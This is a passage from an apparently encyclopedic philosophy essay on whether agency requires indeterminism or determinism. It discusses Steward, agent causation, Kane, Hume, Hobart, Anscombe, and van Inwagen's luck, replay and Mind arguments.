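Compatibilists can accept that agents settle things but deny that this requires an open future. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, agrees with Steward that settling whether something happens means determining it and making a difference to it, but he holds that a causally determined agent can do both. He proposes that an agent settles whether an action occurs if certain of her reasons cause it and their absence would not have caused it. The professor who keeps her hand down during a vote meets this condition whether or not the past determined her reasons.

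The dispute depends on what "settled" means in the second and third lines of the argument. In one sense, a matter is settled as soon as the facts entail how it will turn out. If determinism is true, the early universe settled the professor's vote in this sense, and nothing she did could settle it again. In another sense, whatever makes the difference to how a matter turns out settles it. A last-minute goal settles a football match in this sense, and hardly anyone would deny this on learning that the players' movements were determined. If the argument uses the second sense, its first line is plausible, but the fact that the past entails the vote doesn't stop the professor from settling it. If it uses the first sense, determinism does leave nothing to settle, but the first line then means that acting requires an undetermined future, which is what compatibilists deny.

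Critics say that Steward begs the question. She replies that compatibilists do the same when they assume the causal theory, and that the two accounts should be judged on their merits. Her reply is fair, but it means the four-line argument will not persuade anyone who does not already accept her account of action.

Another difficulty is that physicists might one day show that determinism is true, and it seems absurd that this could reveal that no cat ever stalked a mouse. Steward replies that determinism is a claim about all facts, including biological and economic ones, and that physics alone does not establish whether physical facts fix all the others. She nevertheless allows that physicists might establish determinism, and says she would then withdraw her claim about agency. Her answer is sensible, but it suggests that even she is more confident that agents exist than that they need an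 open future.

### The agent as a cause

If the past leaves more than one action possible, anyone who thinks agency needs an open future has to explain how the agent, rather than chance, determines which one happens. One answer is agent causation. On the usual event-causal view, "Ted caused his trip to the fridge" is shorthand for "Ted's thirst and beliefs caused it." Agent-causalists hold that Ted himself, a persisting thing rather than an event or state, is a cause, and that his causing something does not reduce to causation by states and events in him.

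Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke have developed detailed versions of this view for free actions. One motive for it is the problem Pereboom calls the disappearing agent. Suppose someone's moral reasons favour one option, her self-interested reasons favour another, and both are equally strong. If events are the only causes, and they leave each decision equally likely, then nothing about her settles which one she makes. The view adds the agent herself as a further cause, who is supposed to settle it.

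Steward's version applies to all action. The agent is the whole animal, and its power is its control over its own parts. She argues that typing a sentence requires fingers, eyes, balance and thought to work together, and that listing the earlier state of every part would only replace one vast coincidence with another. To explain the coordination, we have to mention the larger system that organises the parts. This makes it easier to see how an animal could matter to what its neurons do. However, organised systems can also coordinate their parts in a deterministic world, so the argument supports top-down control but not claim C.

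Franklin, in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist*, argues more generally that agent causation has nothing to do with indeterminism. Agent-causalists commonly allow that a person's motives affect how likely she is to use her power in a certain way. A school-leaver choosing between Yale and Harvard might have motives that give him a 0.7 probability of causing a decision for Yale. If 0.7 is possible, Franklin asks, why not 1? The school-leaver would still cause his decision, even though he was certain to do so.

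O'Connor replies that nothing could cause an agent's causing of something. A lit fuse causes an explosion of gas to scatter nearby rocks by causing the first event in the sequence, the release of the gas. An agent's causing of a decision has no such first event, because it begins with the agent, and a person is not the kind of thing that can be an effect. Franklin answers that O'Connor's argument shows only that one familiar model of causing does not apply. One could also define agent causation so that it always involves a power to refrain. But compatibilists could then adopt a nearly identical power that doesn't require the ability to refrain, and libertarians would have to explain what that requirement adds.

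If Franklin is right, the usual libertarian case for agent causation faces a serious problem. Its defenders say that indeterminism among events gives a person no more control than determinism does, and that she gains the missing control by being a cause in her own right. But compatibilists can also hold that she is a cause in her own right, as Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have done. The two sides then differ only over indeterminism, which those defenders say adds no control.

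Franklin applies the same point to Steward, who argues in her 2012 book that no account in terms of events can explain settling. Even if that is true, he says, it shows only that agents must be causes, not that they must be undetermined. This is a good objection to that argument, but it doesn't address her simpler claim that no one can settle what is already settled, which depends on what "settle" means.

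Pereboom raises a separate worry about undetermined agent causes. If each action in a large class has a physical component with a probability of 0.32 under the laws of physics, those components should occur in about 32% of cases. If free agents, and not the physical conditions, decide whether the components occur, it would be a wild coincidence for the agents' choices to match that figure. If the choices don't match it, the laws are wrong about human bodies. This problem does not arise for agents whose choices the laws determine.

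### Kane's torn decisions

Robert Kane wanted a libertarian account of free will without agent causes. His best-known example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being assaulted. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to work on time. Kane proposes that she tries to make both choices at once. In his account, the two efforts interfere with each other, and the conflict causes activity in her brain that is sensitive to undetermined events at a very small scale, so nothing fixes in advance which effort will succeed.

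Whichever choice the businesswoman makes, she succeeds in doing something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table to break it. An undetermined event in his nerves might have made the blow too weak, but if the glass breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have. Unlike him, she is making two efforts at once, and failing at one means succeeding at the other.

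Some critics doubt that anyone can rationally try to make two choices she knows are incompatible. Others, including Pereboom, object that her two sets of reasons leave it to luck which effort succeeds. But Kane at least places indeterminism where it does not disconnect an act from the agent's reasons.

Kane's account gives little support to claim C about agency. He thinks that people form their characters through torn decisions, and that their later acts can be free even if their characters determine them. He therefore allows determined actions, but he thinks a person has free will only if some of their earlier actions were undetermined. Steward, by contrast, thinks every action has to leave something open, even if it is only the timing of a step.

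### Organisms in an unfinished world

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, draw on physics and biology to argue that philosophers have spent too long asking what would follow from determinism, because it is false of our world. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for what we observe, and they read Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as showing that a particle does not have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. If so, the complete and precise state that determinism requires does not exist. They dismiss deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics too quickly, since the experiments they cite rule out only some of them.

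They then argue that large objects are not deterministic either. The exact value of a quantity usually has infinitely many digits, but a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. They infer that the position of even a large object is undefined beyond some number of decimal places. Chaotic systems magnify tiny differences, as the billiard table with the round obstacle does, so a slightly indefinite present leaves their large-scale future open. They cite simulations of three black holes in which the outcome depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, the scale below which they think distance has no meaning. They also take brains to be chaotic, noting that molecules in a cell collide about $10^{14}$ times a second.

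The step about information is open to question, because a particle could have an exact position even if nothing could store or retrieve that position as information. Still, Potter and colleagues hold that the future is open everywhere and all the time, whereas philosophers commonly picture a deterministic brain that occasionally receives a random jolt from a single quantum event. Potter and colleagues find no evidence that human decisions depend on whether one ion goes left or right. They ask how an organism manages to get anything done when the future is so open.

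They answer that the low-level laws leave some causal slack. Since the positions and motions of the particles do not fix what happens next, the way the whole system is organised can help determine it. An animal's nervous system rules out most of what its molecules might otherwise have done, and so brings about what the animal wants. The organisation adds constraints to the laws of physics without breaking or altering them. This reverses the usual libertarian story, in which indeterminism gives agents their freedom. On this view, openness is the ordinary condition of matter, and living things have had to develop control.

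The argument is weakest where it connects slack to control. If physics assigns a probability to each thing the molecules might do, given how they are arranged, then those probabilities already reflect the animal's organisation. The organisation could add something further only by changing the probabilities, which would bring back Pereboom's problem about the 32%. Organisation also constrains what happens in systems that are deterministic for all practical purposes. The paper itself discusses Daniel Dennett's example of a robot designed to damp out random disturbances, and the robot's control system plainly affects where it goes. Potter and colleagues may be right that our world is open and that organisms control themselves in it, but they have not shown that organisms could do so *only* in an open world, which is what claim C requires.

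### What people think determinism takes away

Steward bases much of her case on how people ordinarily think of agents, so it matters whether they think determinism would remove agency. She cites experiments by Shaun Nichols suggesting that people think an agent can either do a thing or not do it, while an inanimate object can do only what its circumstances determine. She admits that his definition of agent causation makes the results hard to interpret.

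Later experiments tested people's intuitions about determinism directly, and at first the results seemed to conflict. In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a supercomputer that uses the laws of nature and the state of the world to predict, before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. 76% of the students they asked said Jeremy robbed it of his own free will, and 83% said he was to blame. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including every decision. When they asked students whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. But when they described a man there who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible.

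Nichols and Knobe suggested that strong emotion distorts people's judgments about the killer. Adam Feltz and Florian Cova (2014) combined many such studies in *Moral Responsibility and Free Will* and found that emotion had only a small effect. The answers to the abstract question have held up better. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2010) put that question to students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia, and most in each place said that no one could be fully responsible in the determined universe.

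Nahmias and Dylan Murray (2010), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, proposed that many people who give this answer have misunderstood determinism. They asked about 250 students whether, in the universe described, people's decisions, wants and beliefs have any effect on what they end up doing. To say that they have no effect is to think that determinism *bypasses* people's thoughts. That is a mistake, because a decision can cause an act in a deterministic world. The more strongly students agreed that thoughts are bypassed, the less free will and responsibility they attributed to people in that universe, with a correlation of about −0.7. Nahmias and Murray concluded that most of the apparent incompatibilists were rejecting something closer to fatalism.

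The correlation does not show which judgment comes first. David Rose and Nichols (2013), in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, argued from further experiments that people first judge that determinism is incompatible with responsibility and only then say that decisions have no effect. They proposed that people say this because they think a determined universe contains no real decisions. If that is right, the ordinary idea of a decision is close to Steward's, and her critics can't dismiss the answers as a simple misunderstanding. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, found that many people who seemed to be compatibilists had also misunderstood determinism, because they imagined that the agent in a determined universe could still have departed from what was determined.

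Most of these experiments concerned free will and blame. They did not address whether a cat in a determined universe could stalk a mouse, the kind of question on which Steward disagrees with other incompatibilists.

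## The case that agency requires determinism

Defenders of claim B hold that nothing acts unless something determines what it does, whereas Steward thinks action requires that something be left undetermined. If Ted went to the fridge and neither his thirst nor anything else about him made the difference, it is hard to see how going there was his doing. Most of the philosophers who have argued this way were writing about free will and blame, and only some of their arguments apply to agency.

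### Hume on acts and character

David Hume set out the argument twice under the heading "Of liberty and necessity", first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Paul Russell says in *Hume's Lengthy Digression* that philosophers have widely credited Hume with the classic defence of compatibilism. Hume uses "necessity" to mean only that similar motives regularly go with similar acts, so that observers can infer one from the other. In the *Enquiry*, he defines "liberty" as the power to act or not act as one wills, which everyone has except prisoners in chains. Necessity and liberty in these senses do not conflict. He rejects liberty in the sense of acts without causes, which he regards as another name for chance.

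Hume argues that even someone who acts capriciously to prove that nothing governs her will has a motive, the wish to show that she is free. People often feel this freedom, but a spectator, he writes, "can commonly infer our actions from our motives and character". Sandis (2019), in *The Soft Science*, quotes Hume's rule that we must judge people's actions by the same maxims we use in reasoning about external objects.

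Hume argues that because people outlast their acts, blaming a person now for something she did last year requires a link between her and the act. The only link he finds is that something lasting in her character caused it. Without that link, she is as innocent after the act as she was at birth, even if the act broke every moral rule. *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and 'Durable Principles of the Mind'* quotes his general principle that an action is virtuous or vicious "only as a sign of some quality or character". Hume supports this principle with examples from ordinary practice. We blame people less for hasty acts than for planned ones, and we also blame them less if they repent and reform. In both cases, the act is a poorer sign of their lasting character.

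The principle is doubtful for acts that are out of character. Suppose a cashier who has been honest for thirty years steals from the till one afternoon. If the theft came from nothing durable in her, Hume has to say that she is not to blame, and most people would disagree. His followers can reply that the theft revealed a weakness she had all along. But if a single act can show a lasting trait, it is unclear which acts the principle excludes. The argument also applies only to praise and blame. A spider has no virtues or vices, so we can't use the argument to determine whether the spider's run across the web must have a cause.

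Hume believed that every human act has a cause, but he argued for this separately. In his example, a peasant may say only that a clock often goes wrong, while a clockmaker looks inside and finds the grain of dust that stops it. Hume thinks irregular human behaviour has hidden causes too. This is evidence that our acts are caused, but it doesn't show that they must be caused to count as acts.

### Hobart on power and authorship

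The fullest case for claim B is *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (Hobart, 1934), which the American philosopher Dickinson Miller published under the name R. E. Hobart. Hobart argues that free will is consistent with determinism and implies determination. He says he means free will in the ordinary sense, including guilt, desert and the ability to have done otherwise.

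He thinks his opponents are wrong to refuse to analyze free will. He retells a story about a German pastor who explained to his villagers how each part of a locomotive worked. They nodded and then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. Libertarians, in his view, make the same mistake when they say that an inner self does the deciding, independently of the person's motives. The questions we asked about the person then apply to the inner self. Either it decided as it did because it preferred to, or its decision had no source.

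For Hobart, a power consists in a law connecting one thing with another. "I can lift a lamp" means that if I grasp it and push upwards, it will rise. Likewise, "I can choose either" means that whichever option I come to prefer, the corresponding act of will follows. This is a form of the conditional analysis of "can", and it has the faults shown by the case of Danielle and the blond dog. But Hobart adds that an undetermined will would take the power away, a point that others who use the analysis seldom make. If a person's future preferences don't control her future choice, she can't say beforehand that she will choose an option if she prefers it. She can truthfully say only that she doesn't know which choice will occur.

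Hobart's best-known argument is that, to the extent that nothing determines an act of will, it does not come from anything the person is or cares about. It is as if a demon had dropped it into his mind, or his legs had suddenly carried him somewhere he did not want to go. Hobart concludes that such an event would interfere with the person's freedom. He calls determinism "free will expressed in the passive voice", because the libertarian says "I produce my volitions" and the determinist says "my volitions are produced by me".

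Unlike Hume's argument, this one applies to agency. If a spider's legs ran across the web whether or not it was hungry and whether or not a thread had shaken, the spider would not be chasing a fly. But the argument's example of a man whose legs carry him away against his wishes doesn't show that agency requires determinism. He has lost control of his legs, but he would have lost it just as surely if a seizure had fully determined every movement. He lacks a connection between his movements and his preferences. Determinism doesn't guarantee that connection, and an undetermined act can still have it to some degree, since his preferences might have made the act very likely without making it certain.

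### Praise, blame and remorse

Hobart thinks that when we reproach ourselves, we already assume that our character produces our acts. People say "How selfish of me!" or "How thoughtless!" and are ashamed that they had it in them to do such a thing. When we praise someone for an act, we likewise describe her, with admiration, as the sort of person who does such things, and we withdraw the praise if we learn that the happy result was an accident. He argues that libertarians therefore contradict themselves, because they want to call a man good for his free acts yet say that those acts, insofar as they are free, did not come from his goodness.

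He makes a similar point about prediction. Suppose someone is alone in a room with £1,000 of another person's money, and no one would ever know if he took it. It is no insult to predict that he won't, and it is more insulting to say that he is a free being and there is no telling what he will do. Calling someone "reliable" or "trustworthy" is itself a prediction.

The obvious objection is that nobody makes his own original character. Hobart agrees, but says that we blame a man for his acts, not for making the character they came from. To make his original character, a man would have needed an earlier one to make it with. The man still produced the act even though the past produced it through him, just as the earth bears apples by bearing apple trees.

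How much this establishes depends on what blame is. Hobart promises to keep its full ordinary meaning, but he doesn't believe that wrongdoers should suffer simply because they did wrong. He holds that the aims of justice are to secure restitution, stop the offender from repeating the offence and deter others. Punishment with these aims clearly requires acts to depend on motives, because a threat is useless against someone whose motives don't affect what he does. A philosopher who thinks that some people deserve to suffer even if no good comes of it could accept all this and still say that Hobart hasn't discussed desert.

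### Cause and constraint

Hobart argues that, contrary to what many people feel, causes can determine what a person does without forcing him to do it, because compulsion is only one kind of causation. Someone who seizes a man and moves his arm compels him, but someone who gives him reasons he accepts causes him to act without compelling him. His own wishes do not compel him either, because he has no separate set of preferences for them to overpower. Nor does a tight causal connection amount to compulsion, just as the ligaments that bind a person's bones together do not restrain her but enable her to walk.

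Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, had made the same distinction in 1930, and he traced the mistake to the word "law". A state uses laws to prescribe what citizens must do, with penalties if they refuse, whereas laws of nature describe what happens. Kepler's laws do not force planets to follow ellipses, and psychological laws do not force people to want things against their will. For Schlick, the opposite of freedom is compulsion, as when someone locks a person up or threatens her with a gun.

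A. J. Ayer took up the distinction in 1946 and tried to say what counts as constraint. A man with a pistol at his head is not free, and neither is someone so used to obeying another person that she no longer considers whether to obey. An ordinary thief is free in a way that a kleptomaniac is not, because he wouldn't steal if he decided not to, whereas the kleptomaniac would steal anyway. Ayer thinks people confuse causes with constraints because they imagine an effect as a prisoner trying to escape from its cause. In his view, causation means only that events of one type regularly accompany events of another.

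His examples are of two kinds. The kleptomaniac's decisions have no effect on what he does, so his condition threatens his agency, at least over stealing. The man at gunpoint is in full control of his hands, and he gives up his wallet because he has weighed the alternatives and prefers to live. The gunman leaves his victim's agency intact and takes away only a choice that he ought to have had.

Incompatibilists can accept the distinction, because the seven lines of the Consequence Argument concern what anyone has a choice about, not compulsion. Even if the distinction removes a reason for thinking that determinism excludes freedom, it supports only claim A, not claim B, since an act that no one compelled might also be undetermined.

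Ayer argues for claim B with a dilemma. If my choice is an accident, no one can reasonably hold me responsible for it. If it isn't, it presumably has a causal explanation, which leads back to determinism. This last step works only if causal explanations are always deterministic. Philippa Foot challenged the argument in 1957, and David Wiggins later suggested that a person's life might unfold without being determined and still make sense in terms of her purposes. If someone gives up her job to look after her father, her love for him explains the decision even if it did not make any other decision impossible.

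### Yudkowsky's version

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put the argument in terms of physics in two 2008 blog posts, "Thou Art Physics" and "Timeless Control". A person is part of the physical world, and her deliberation is one of the physical processes by which the present leads to the future. If physics did not determine the future, he argues, she could not determine it either. He calls this position "requiredism" because he thinks choice, control and responsibility require determinism. In his view, determinism troubles people because they picture themselves and physics as competing to determine the future.

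Hobart had made the point about rivalry in answer to the physicist Arthur Eddington, who asked what significance his struggle to give up smoking could have if the laws of physics already determined that he would have a pipe between his lips the next day. Hobart replied that this confuses determinism with fatalism, since in a deterministic world the laws lead to the pipe only through Eddington's losing the struggle.

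"Timeless Control" addresses the related idea that the future is already there. Yudkowsky answers that the word "already" mixes two views of the world. From inside time, a decision comes before its result, while from outside time nothing is there beforehand and the two are just causally related. Control consists in that causal relation, which is the same in both views.

Whether Yudkowsky's main inference supports claim B depends on the word "determine". If determining the future means fixing it completely, he is trivially right, because a person is part of physics, so whatever she fixes, physics fixes. It doesn't follow that she has to fix the future to act on it. A doctor who gives a patient a drug that works four times out of five has done something about the illness, even if nothing fixes in advance whether the patient will recover. Yudkowsky also asks for less than universal determinism.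 He says agents need at least patches of determinism, covering the parts of the world they control.

### Anscombe on causes that do not necessitate

All these arguments start from the claim that an act must come from the agent and conclude that something about the agent must determine it. Anscombe denied that this follows in *Causality and Determination*, her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge. She said that nearly all philosophers from Aristotle to Bertrand Russell had assumed that a cause makes its effect necessary, or at least that an exceptionless generalisation connects the two. She thought that causation is simply a matter of an effect coming from its cause, as a child comes from its parents, and that whether the effect had to come is a further question.

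One of her examples is infection. If a patient falls ill with a contagious disease after a single contact with someone who has it, we know where the patient caught it. Yet a doctor asked just after the contact could have said only that the patient might fall ill or might not. So we can know the cause without knowing whether it made the illness inevitable.

Steward examines this argument in *What does Causality have to do with Necessity?* and thinks it is inconclusive. An opponent would say that the contact was only part of the cause, along with how long it lasted, the patient's age and whether she had been vaccinated. Perhaps all of these together did make the illness inevitable. Anscombe asks why we should suppose there is always such a set of conditions. But she allows that people can recognise causes without understanding what causation is, and in that case they might be recognising necessity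 without realising it.

Another of her cases is harder to answer in this way. Someone wires a bomb to explode if a Geiger counter reaches a certain reading, and puts the counter near radioactive material. Suppose that nothing determines whether enough atoms decay to produce that reading. If the bomb goes off, the person who set it up plainly caused the explosion. Listing further conditions doesn't help the opponent, because by hypothesis no list of them would have guaranteed the explosion.

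Donald Davidson held that whenever one event causes another, some law covers the two under some description, even if we don't know what the law is. A defender of claim B could add that acts are events caused by motives, and conclude that a law connects each act with its motive. To reach determinism, she would have to show that these laws are never probabilistic, and in the bomb case it seems that one could be. Even if she succeeded, she would have shown only that events with causes have determining causes, and a world with agents might also contain events with no cause.

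Anscombe thought that freedom needs physical indeterminism, but her objection to Hobart does not depend on this. If causes need not necessitate their effects, an act can come from a person's character even though the same character, in the same circumstances, might have led to a different act. Hobart's slogan about the passive voice obscures this possibility, because the sentence it turns round is about producing volitions, and producing something does not always make it inevitable. Carr (2022), in *Causality, determination and necessitation in free human action*, also draws on Anscombe, and argues against the common assumption that a free agent determines her own action as an efficient cause, that is, by bringing it about in the way a push brings about a movement.

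### How much determinism an agent would need

There are three conclusions that someone might draw from the arguments of Hume and Hobart. *Universal determinism* is claim B itself, that every possible world containing agents is deterministic throughout. *Determination by motives* is the claim that when something acts, its motives and its view of the circumstances leave no chance of its doing anything else. Writing $M$ for those motives and circumstances and $A$ for the act, this requires

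$$P(A \mid M) = 1,$$

where $P$ is objective chance. *Reliable dependence* requires only that $P(A \mid M)$ be high, and much higher than the chance of the same act if the agent had wanted something else. "Motives" has to be read broadly here, so that a spider's hunger counts.

| What agency is said to need | Could agents exist if one atom on a distant star decayed by chance? | Could someone act if her motives made the act only 98% likely? |
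|---|---|---|
| Universal determinism | no | no |
| Determination by motives | yes | no |
| Reliable dependence | yes | yes |

Universal determinism makes by far the strongest claim about physics of the three, but it does not guarantee the other two. In a deterministic world, a man's seizures are as determined as his decisions, but the seizures don't depend on what he wants.

Early in the paper, Hobart declines to assert universal determinism and claims "only that it is true in so far as we have free will". He leaves room for slight undetermined swerves and an element of absolute chance, and says only that these would reduce freedom. So on his view, a world could contain both free people and chance events, which claim B rules out. The paper's title refers to determination, a relation between a person and her acts, but later writers have sometimes misquoted the word as "determinism".

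Hobart's arguments show at most that agency requires a person's motives to determine her acts, which doesn't require deterministic physics. A chance event in an atom on a distant star makes no difference to whether her legs obey her, whether she can lift a lamp, or whether her generosity produced her gift. Chance inside her own body need not make a difference either. Her wish to lift the lamp is compatible with many micro-states of her brain. Suppose chance decides which micro-state follows which, but every path from those micro-states leads to a state in which her arm goes up. Her wish then determines the movement even though the microphysics is indeterministic. Hobart's laws connect wishes with acts of will and acts of will with movements, and like Hume's regularities between motives and acts, they concern large-scale facts. They can hold without exception whatever the individual particles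 do.

It is less obvious whether the arguments show that motives must determine acts. Hobart's account of power seems to, because he says that if a person wants to will something, the act of will *will* take place. But ordinary powers tolerate some failure. A good darts player can hit the bullseye although she sometimes misses, and it would be odd to say that she loses this ability if her misses turn out to be due to chance rather than hidden tremors in her arm. The argument from praise requires an even weaker link between motive and act. Hobart defines character as the sum of a person's tendencies to act, taken in their relative strength, and tendencies can have exceptions. A friend who keeps 98 promises out of 100 is reliable. The example of the legs rules out acts unrelated to what the agent wants, but those are also ruled out if acts depend reliably, though not perfectly, on what the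 agent wants.

There is also reason to doubt that agency requires motives to determine acts without exception. On indeterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics, almost any large-scale event has a minute chance of not happening, including the rising of a healthy arm. If the probability of an act given its motives, $P(A \mid M)$, had to be exactly 1, discovering that one of those interpretations is correct might show that nobody had ever lifted a lamp. Steward holds that agency requires indeterminism, so on her view discovering that determinism is true might show the same thing.

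Hobart avoids the difficulty because he claims only that an act fails to be the person's own *in proportion* as it is undetermined. A one-in-a-billion chance that her arm stays down therefore makes her act almost no less her own. His arguments establish something close to reliable dependence, and suggest that more dependence is always better. A defender of determination by motives might answer that even a small remaining chance matters, because nothing about the darts player settles whether this throw will be one of her misses. This argument about luck needs premises that are not in Hobart's paper.

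## Whether chance takes away control

Philosophers have given three main arguments that chance leaves people without control over what they do. If any of them succeeds, control requires that motives fully determine acts, and it is not enough for acts to depend reliably on motives. Claim B, that agency requires determinism, would still be too strong because it concerns the whole world, but its defenders would be right that everything between a motive and an act must be deterministic.

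### Two people with the same past

In van Inwagen's example, Jane is deciding whether to confess or keep up a deception, and she confesses though nothing determined that she would. Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, sets out the luck argument by comparing her with Twin-Jane, who stays silent in a possible world with the same laws and exactly the same past up to the moment of choice.

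1. If nothing determined Jane's confession, there could be a Twin-Jane who stays silent.
2. Up to the moment of choice, the two have the same character, reasons and state of mind, so nothing about them explains why they choose differently.
3. The difference between them is therefore a matter of luck.
4. If the difference is a matter of luck, Jane did not freely confess.

Alfred Mele has developed the luck argument in the most detail. Mackie distinguishes it from a simpler worry about control, which van Inwagen illustrates with an electrical pulse in Jane's brain. The pulse is approaching a fork. Jane will confess if it goes left and stay silent if it goes right, and nothing determines which way it goes. She can't make it go left, because then its path would be determined. Agent-causalists reply that Jane, who is not an event, can determine what no earlier event determined. Even if they are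 right, the luck argument remains, because Twin-Jane determines her own silence in the same way, and nothing explains why one causes a confession and the other doesn't.

The weak point is the step from line 3 to line 4. In line 3, "luck" means only that no earlier difference explains the later one. A poker player's cards are luck in the ordinary sense because she has no influence over them, and the argument has not shown that Jane has no influence over her confession.

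Christopher Franklin, who rejects all three arguments, adds that whether an explanation is available depends partly on what the listener already knows, but an agent's control does not. He uses van Inwagen's example of a thief about to rob a church poor box. The thief remembers promising his dying mother to live a good life and leaves the money alone. The promise explains why he refrained, even if he might have stolen. Philosophers disagree about whether it also explains why he refrained *rather than* stole.

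The argument does raise a difficulty about praise. Anyone who admires Jane more than Twin-Jane can't base this on her character before she chose, because Twin-Jane had the same character. But the argument gives no reason to deny that both of them act, since each has her own reasons for speaking or staying silent.

### A thousand and one replays

Van Inwagen's replay argument uses imagined repetitions of a choice to put a number on the chance involved. Alice is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state shortly before her choice and lets events run again, many times. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012), a page on a philosophy-teaching site, quotes the figures from van Inwagen's paper "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000). After about a hundred replays, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After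 1,001, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times.

Anyone watching would become convinced that whether Alice lies or tells the truth in the next replay is a matter of chance, with a probability of about one half for each. Since every replay starts from the same state as the original choice, the original was a matter of chance too. Van Inwagen then asks how Alice could have been able to tell the truth and able to lie if it was merely a matter of chance which one she did.

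He supports this step with a case about promising. A candidate for office asks a friend to promise not to reveal a damaging secret. The friend knows there is an objective chance of 0.43 that he will reveal it, so he is in no position to promise. But if he believed he was able to keep quiet, he would be in a position to promise. Van Inwagen concludes that the friend should not believe he is able to keep quiet.

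Van Inwagen thinks that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out, so he believes something must be wrong with the replay argument, but he can't say what. He used the argument mainly to show that agent causation doesn't help, since Alice would still choose differently in different replays even if she herself caused each choice.

Franklin objects that the friend in the promising case can do nothing beforehand to change the 0.43 probability, whereas people can usually make up their minds to keep quiet, which makes it much more likely that they will. He also denies that chance removes Alice's ability to tell the truth. She would lack that ability if she tried to tell the truth and a lie came out half the time, but the replays differ in whether she chooses to tell it.

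Pruss (2022) replies by treating the replays as evidence. He argues that every pattern other than a mixed one would either count against Alice's control or be neutral. If so, a mixed result must be neutral or count in favour of her control, since the possible results of a test can't all count against the same claim. But compatibilists would disagree about one of the other patterns. If Alice told the truth in all 1,001 replays because she is honest, they would take that as a sign of control.

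Shabo poses a more difficult challenge in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, arguing that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined acts from openly randomized outcomes, which nobody would count as exercises of free will. The challenge remains even if Alice's chances depend on her reasons, so that a more honest Alice would tell the truth in 950 replays. We can imagine a device that reads her reasons, sets the odds to match and then draws at random. Libertarians can reply that the device would come between Alice and her act, whereas the events in her brain are her choosing. They then have to explain why that difference matters to freedom.

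### The Mind argument

Van Inwagen named the Mind argument after the philosophical journal *Mind*, which, as Peped notes, often published objections of this kind. In his formal version, which doesn't mention luck, he imagines a box with a button, a red light and a green light. Pressing the button makes one of the lights flash, but nothing determines which. Someone who has to press it seems to have no choice about which light flashes. Van Inwagen concludes more generally that no one has a choice about whether an undetermined event follows its cause.

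Let $D$ be the proposition that the thief had the beliefs and desires that led him to refrain, and let $R$ be the proposition that he refrained. As before, $\mathbf{N}p$ means that $p$ is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about it.

1. $\mathbf{N}D$, a premise: he had no choice about those beliefs and desires
2. $\mathbf{N}(D \rightarrow R)$, a premise: $R$ followed $D$ by chance
3. $\mathbf{N}R$, from 1 and 2 by Beta

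The Consequence Argument ends with the same step, from $\mathbf{N}L$ and $\mathbf{N}(L \rightarrow P)$ to $\mathbf{N}P$, where $L$ states the laws of nature and $P$ is any truth. Anyone who accepts Beta therefore faces both arguments. If the premises of both are true, no one has a choice about what she does, whether or not her acts are determined. A compatibilist can reject both arguments by rejecting Beta, but a libertarian who uses Beta against compatibilists has to find a false premise in the Mind argument.

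Repairing Beta helps the libertarian. Widerker's version applies only where one fact logically entails another, and $D$ does not entail $R$, since the thief might have stolen with the same beliefs and desires. $D$ and $D \rightarrow R$ together entail $R$, but the argument would then need the premise that no one has a choice about the two together. Deriving that premise from lines 1 and 2 requires agglomeration, the principle that Sally's untossed coin refutes. The Consequence Argument doesn't have this problem, because it is plausible in its own right that no one has a choice about the past and the laws together.

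Van Inwagen's own repair, which reads $\mathbf{N}$ as "untouchable", has a similar result. Line 2 then means that no one was able to do anything that might have made $D \rightarrow R$ false. If the thief had stolen while he had those beliefs and desires, $D \rightarrow R$ would have been false, so line 2 is true only if he was unable to steal in that state. Libertarians deny that he was unable to, and the box with the lights does not show that they are wrong.

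### Where the chance falls

Kane's reply to all these arguments is that his businesswoman succeeds at something she was trying to do, whichever way her torn decision goes. In *Libertarianism* (2009), he explains that he wants indeterminism because he thinks free will requires the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of one's own purposes. But Mackie notes that Kane concedes the businesswoman may have "diminished control over each option considered separately".

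His reply is a good answer to the charge that undetermined acts are not acts at all, but it is less satisfying as a defence of free will. In *Taking Hobart Seriously*, Cyr asks what the businesswoman gains from the fact that her successful effort to reach the meeting might have failed. Removing an obstacle that kept her from stopping to help would have made her freer, but it is hard to see how making her effort less reliable gives her more control.

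Franklin thinks Kane puts the indeterminism in the wrong place. Because chance comes after the businesswoman's efforts, she is in much the same position as the person who has pressed the button and is waiting for a light. Franklin puts it earlier, between a person's reasons and her choice. Her desires, beliefs and upbringing leave open what she will choose, but once she has chosen, the act can follow with certainty.

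Franklin argues that indeterminism at this point doesn't take away any power the person would otherwise have had. On the usual causal theory, she controls her choice when her reasons cause it in the right way, and they can do that without making it inevitable. Some philosophers, including Ishtiyaque Haji, object that she could not have *ensured* the choice. Franklin replies with an example. Suppose nothing determined that a diner would order a salad. Earlier in the day, he might still have had the power to guarantee it by making a resolution, even though he didn't use that power.

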